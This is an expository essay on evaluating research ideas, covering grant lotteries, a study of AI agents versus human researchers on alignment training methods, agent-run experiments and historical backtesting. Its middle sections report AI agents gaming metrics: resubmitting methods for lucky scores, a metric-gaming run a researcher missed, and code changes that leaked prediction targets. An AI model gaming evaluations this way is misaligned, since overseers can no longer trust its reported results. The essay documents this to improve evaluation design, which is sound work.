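Some research funders, including the European Research Council and the British Academy, already choose projects partly at random (*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). Most draw at random from all proposals that meet a minimum standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws only from proposals near the funding line that a statistical model can't reliably rank, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* feature.

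The German scheme "Experiment!" provides the most informative evidence about reviewers, because a jury chose some of its projects and a lottery chose others. In 2017 it received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17 directly and 85 entered the lottery, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. DORA, an organisation that promotes better research assessment, reports in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that projects chosen by the jury and by lottery later had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers. This fits the evidence that reviewers are poor at ranking good proposals, but the scheme made only 183 grants in total, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

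However, the draw included only the 14% or so of applications that the foundation's staff and jury rated highest, so it couldn't show whether they were right about the rest. Funders could find out by adding a few rejected proposals to the draw, but they are understandably reluctant to spend money on work that reviewers consider bad. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* objects even to ordinary lotteries because they can fund a weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. The objection is good if the aim is to fund the best research, but an evaluation needs to include some of those weaker proposals.

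Lotteries also change who applies. The British Academy introduced its lottery partly to reduce the burden on assessors, but applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues) found that submissions from women increased in a German programme that holds the draw before the review. An evaluation should therefore collect all its ideas under the same selection rule.

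Later funding is also a poor outcome for testing reviewers' scores, since a grant may increase it without improving the research. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study of early-career researchers with nearly identical review scores. Over eight years, those who had narrowly won a grant raised more than twice as much further funding as those who had narrowly lost, and the study did not find that better research explained the difference. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 researchers in New Zealand who had won or lost a funding lottery. The winners had 0.95 times as many publications and 1.06 times as many citations as the losers, although the true ratios could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4.

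### Measuring results without ratings

In some fields, organisers can skip ratings and compare ideas by their results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs, in small language models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

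For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The AI methods were real improvements, and they also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents never saw. But the two sides did not have equal chances, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, while researchers supplied about four ideas per failure and could not revise them. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they had made about 20 attempts by the time they overtook the researchers.

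The agents also benefit from taking the best of many noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value, compared with about one for the luckiest of four. That much luck is unlikely to explain the 65-point gap on deception, but it could matter where the two sides were close. A fairer test of taste would compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first proposals, or let the researchers revise theirs after seeing results.

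Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from one human idea each, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In two other runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method for power seeking did much better in a separate audit of the model's behaviour, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse, so novelty again did not reliably predict better results.

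This kind of test covers the ability to find a solution once someone has chosen the problem and built a way to measure it. It doesn't cover the ability to notice a failure that has no benchmark, which may need more taste.

Measured results can mislead too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the metric and a researcher who knew the task well missed it. Organisers should therefore keep the agents' full logs and have someone read them.

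### Having AI agents carry out ideas

Step 7 is affordable on a large scale only if AI agents can do most of the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, testing one idea for speeding up the training of a small language model used eight graphics processors for 25 minutes, or about 3.3 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, each idea cost $10 to test, compared with about $2,660 in the execution study. Longer research costs more, and Anthropic spent about $18,000 on an earlier project in which agents did 800 hours of alignment research, or $22 per agent-hour.

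When experiments take few resources to run, a search guided by their results can find good methods. One such search raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

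But agents don't test all ideas equally well. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complex. This became a serious problem when the researchers trained a model to propose high-scoring ideas and counted failed runs as zero. Over the course of training, versions of two simple changes grew from 51 to 119 of every 128 ideas. The average score rose, but the best score did not. A laboratory that judged ideas this way would learn to prefer ideas that are easy for its agent to program.

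An evaluation can limit this bias by reporting "did not run" separately from "ran and failed", and by having people implement a random sample of the ideas that did not run. It should also check what made the successful ideas work. The 69.4% came from carefully tuning settings. In early tests on the other task, models several times changed the code in a way that let the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict. Also, a method that helps a small model in an experiment may not help a large one.

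### Backtesting against later discoveries

Backtesting avoids both the cost and the wait. An AI system reads only papers published before a certain date and proposes questions, and organisers then check what later papers found. Mao (2026) did this in astronomy in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, mostly with a cutoff at the end of 2020. A judge decided whether later papers answered each question, made progress on it, raised it independently or did not address it, and whether they refuted the assumption behind it.

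The choice of outcome matters a great deal. Later papers engaged in some way with 96% of a language model's questions, but they also engaged with 73% of questions made by filling in templates at random, so a high engagement rate is weak evidence of taste. They answered only 15% of the language model's questions, compared with 39% of those from a method that started from the structure of the evidence in earlier papers.

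The main danger is that a language model may have trained on the later papers. Restricting its input doesn't help, because it may already have memorized the discoveries. Mao therefore used four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, and the papers after the last cutoff were all published after the model was trained. If memorization had been helping the model generate questions that later papers answered, its success rate should have dropped at the last cutoff. The rate stayed flat, at about the level of the random templates, so the model showed little specific foresight whether or not it could have memorized the answers.

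Backtesting still relies on expert judgment, since someone has to decide whether a later paper answers a question. Two people who labelled the same 90 items agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Labels from leading AI models agreed with one another much more (0.60), but they matched the people's labels only about as well as the two people's labels matched each other. A backtest also rewards questions that other scientists happened to pursue. Mao acknowledges that an excellent question can go unanswered because nobody has the instrument to answer it.

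The cleanest design scores systems' questions against papers published later, which no current model can have read. In August 2026, Mao published 200 questions from four systems, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030.

### Research that nobody can score yet

Testing ideas by their results tends to neglect research whose value appears only after decades or in ways that nobody can measure. Trattner and LaRosa compare a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers to one who wants to study them in English. The English project already has data and measures of success, so it would do better in a feasibility review and in any quick experiment. If such tests always decide which project goes ahead, past neglect of the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

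Trattner and LaRosa argue that experts can still establish whether a method is credible and whether someone has already answered the question. Experts can also forecast a project's early results, and an evaluation could test this using the small preparation grants that Trattner and LaRosa propose. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty they resolve, and the evaluation could score experts on whether they predicted what the funded work would find. Accurate forecasts would be only weak evidence that an expert can judge long-term importance, but poor ones would be a reason to doubt it.

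Importance depends partly on values, so organisers should ask about it separately and report who answered. They can also ask people other than researchers. The James Lind Alliance, for example, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to decide which unanswered health questions matter most, but the answers come from studies.

For the monitoring proposal, experts could forecast now how much an AI model's attacks will improve, and a laboratory could check the forecast within months. The importance of the result depends on how much future AI systems will be able to observe of the software that monitors them. Experts who consider the proposal important can write down their assumption about this, with a probability and a date, so that someone can eventually score it.
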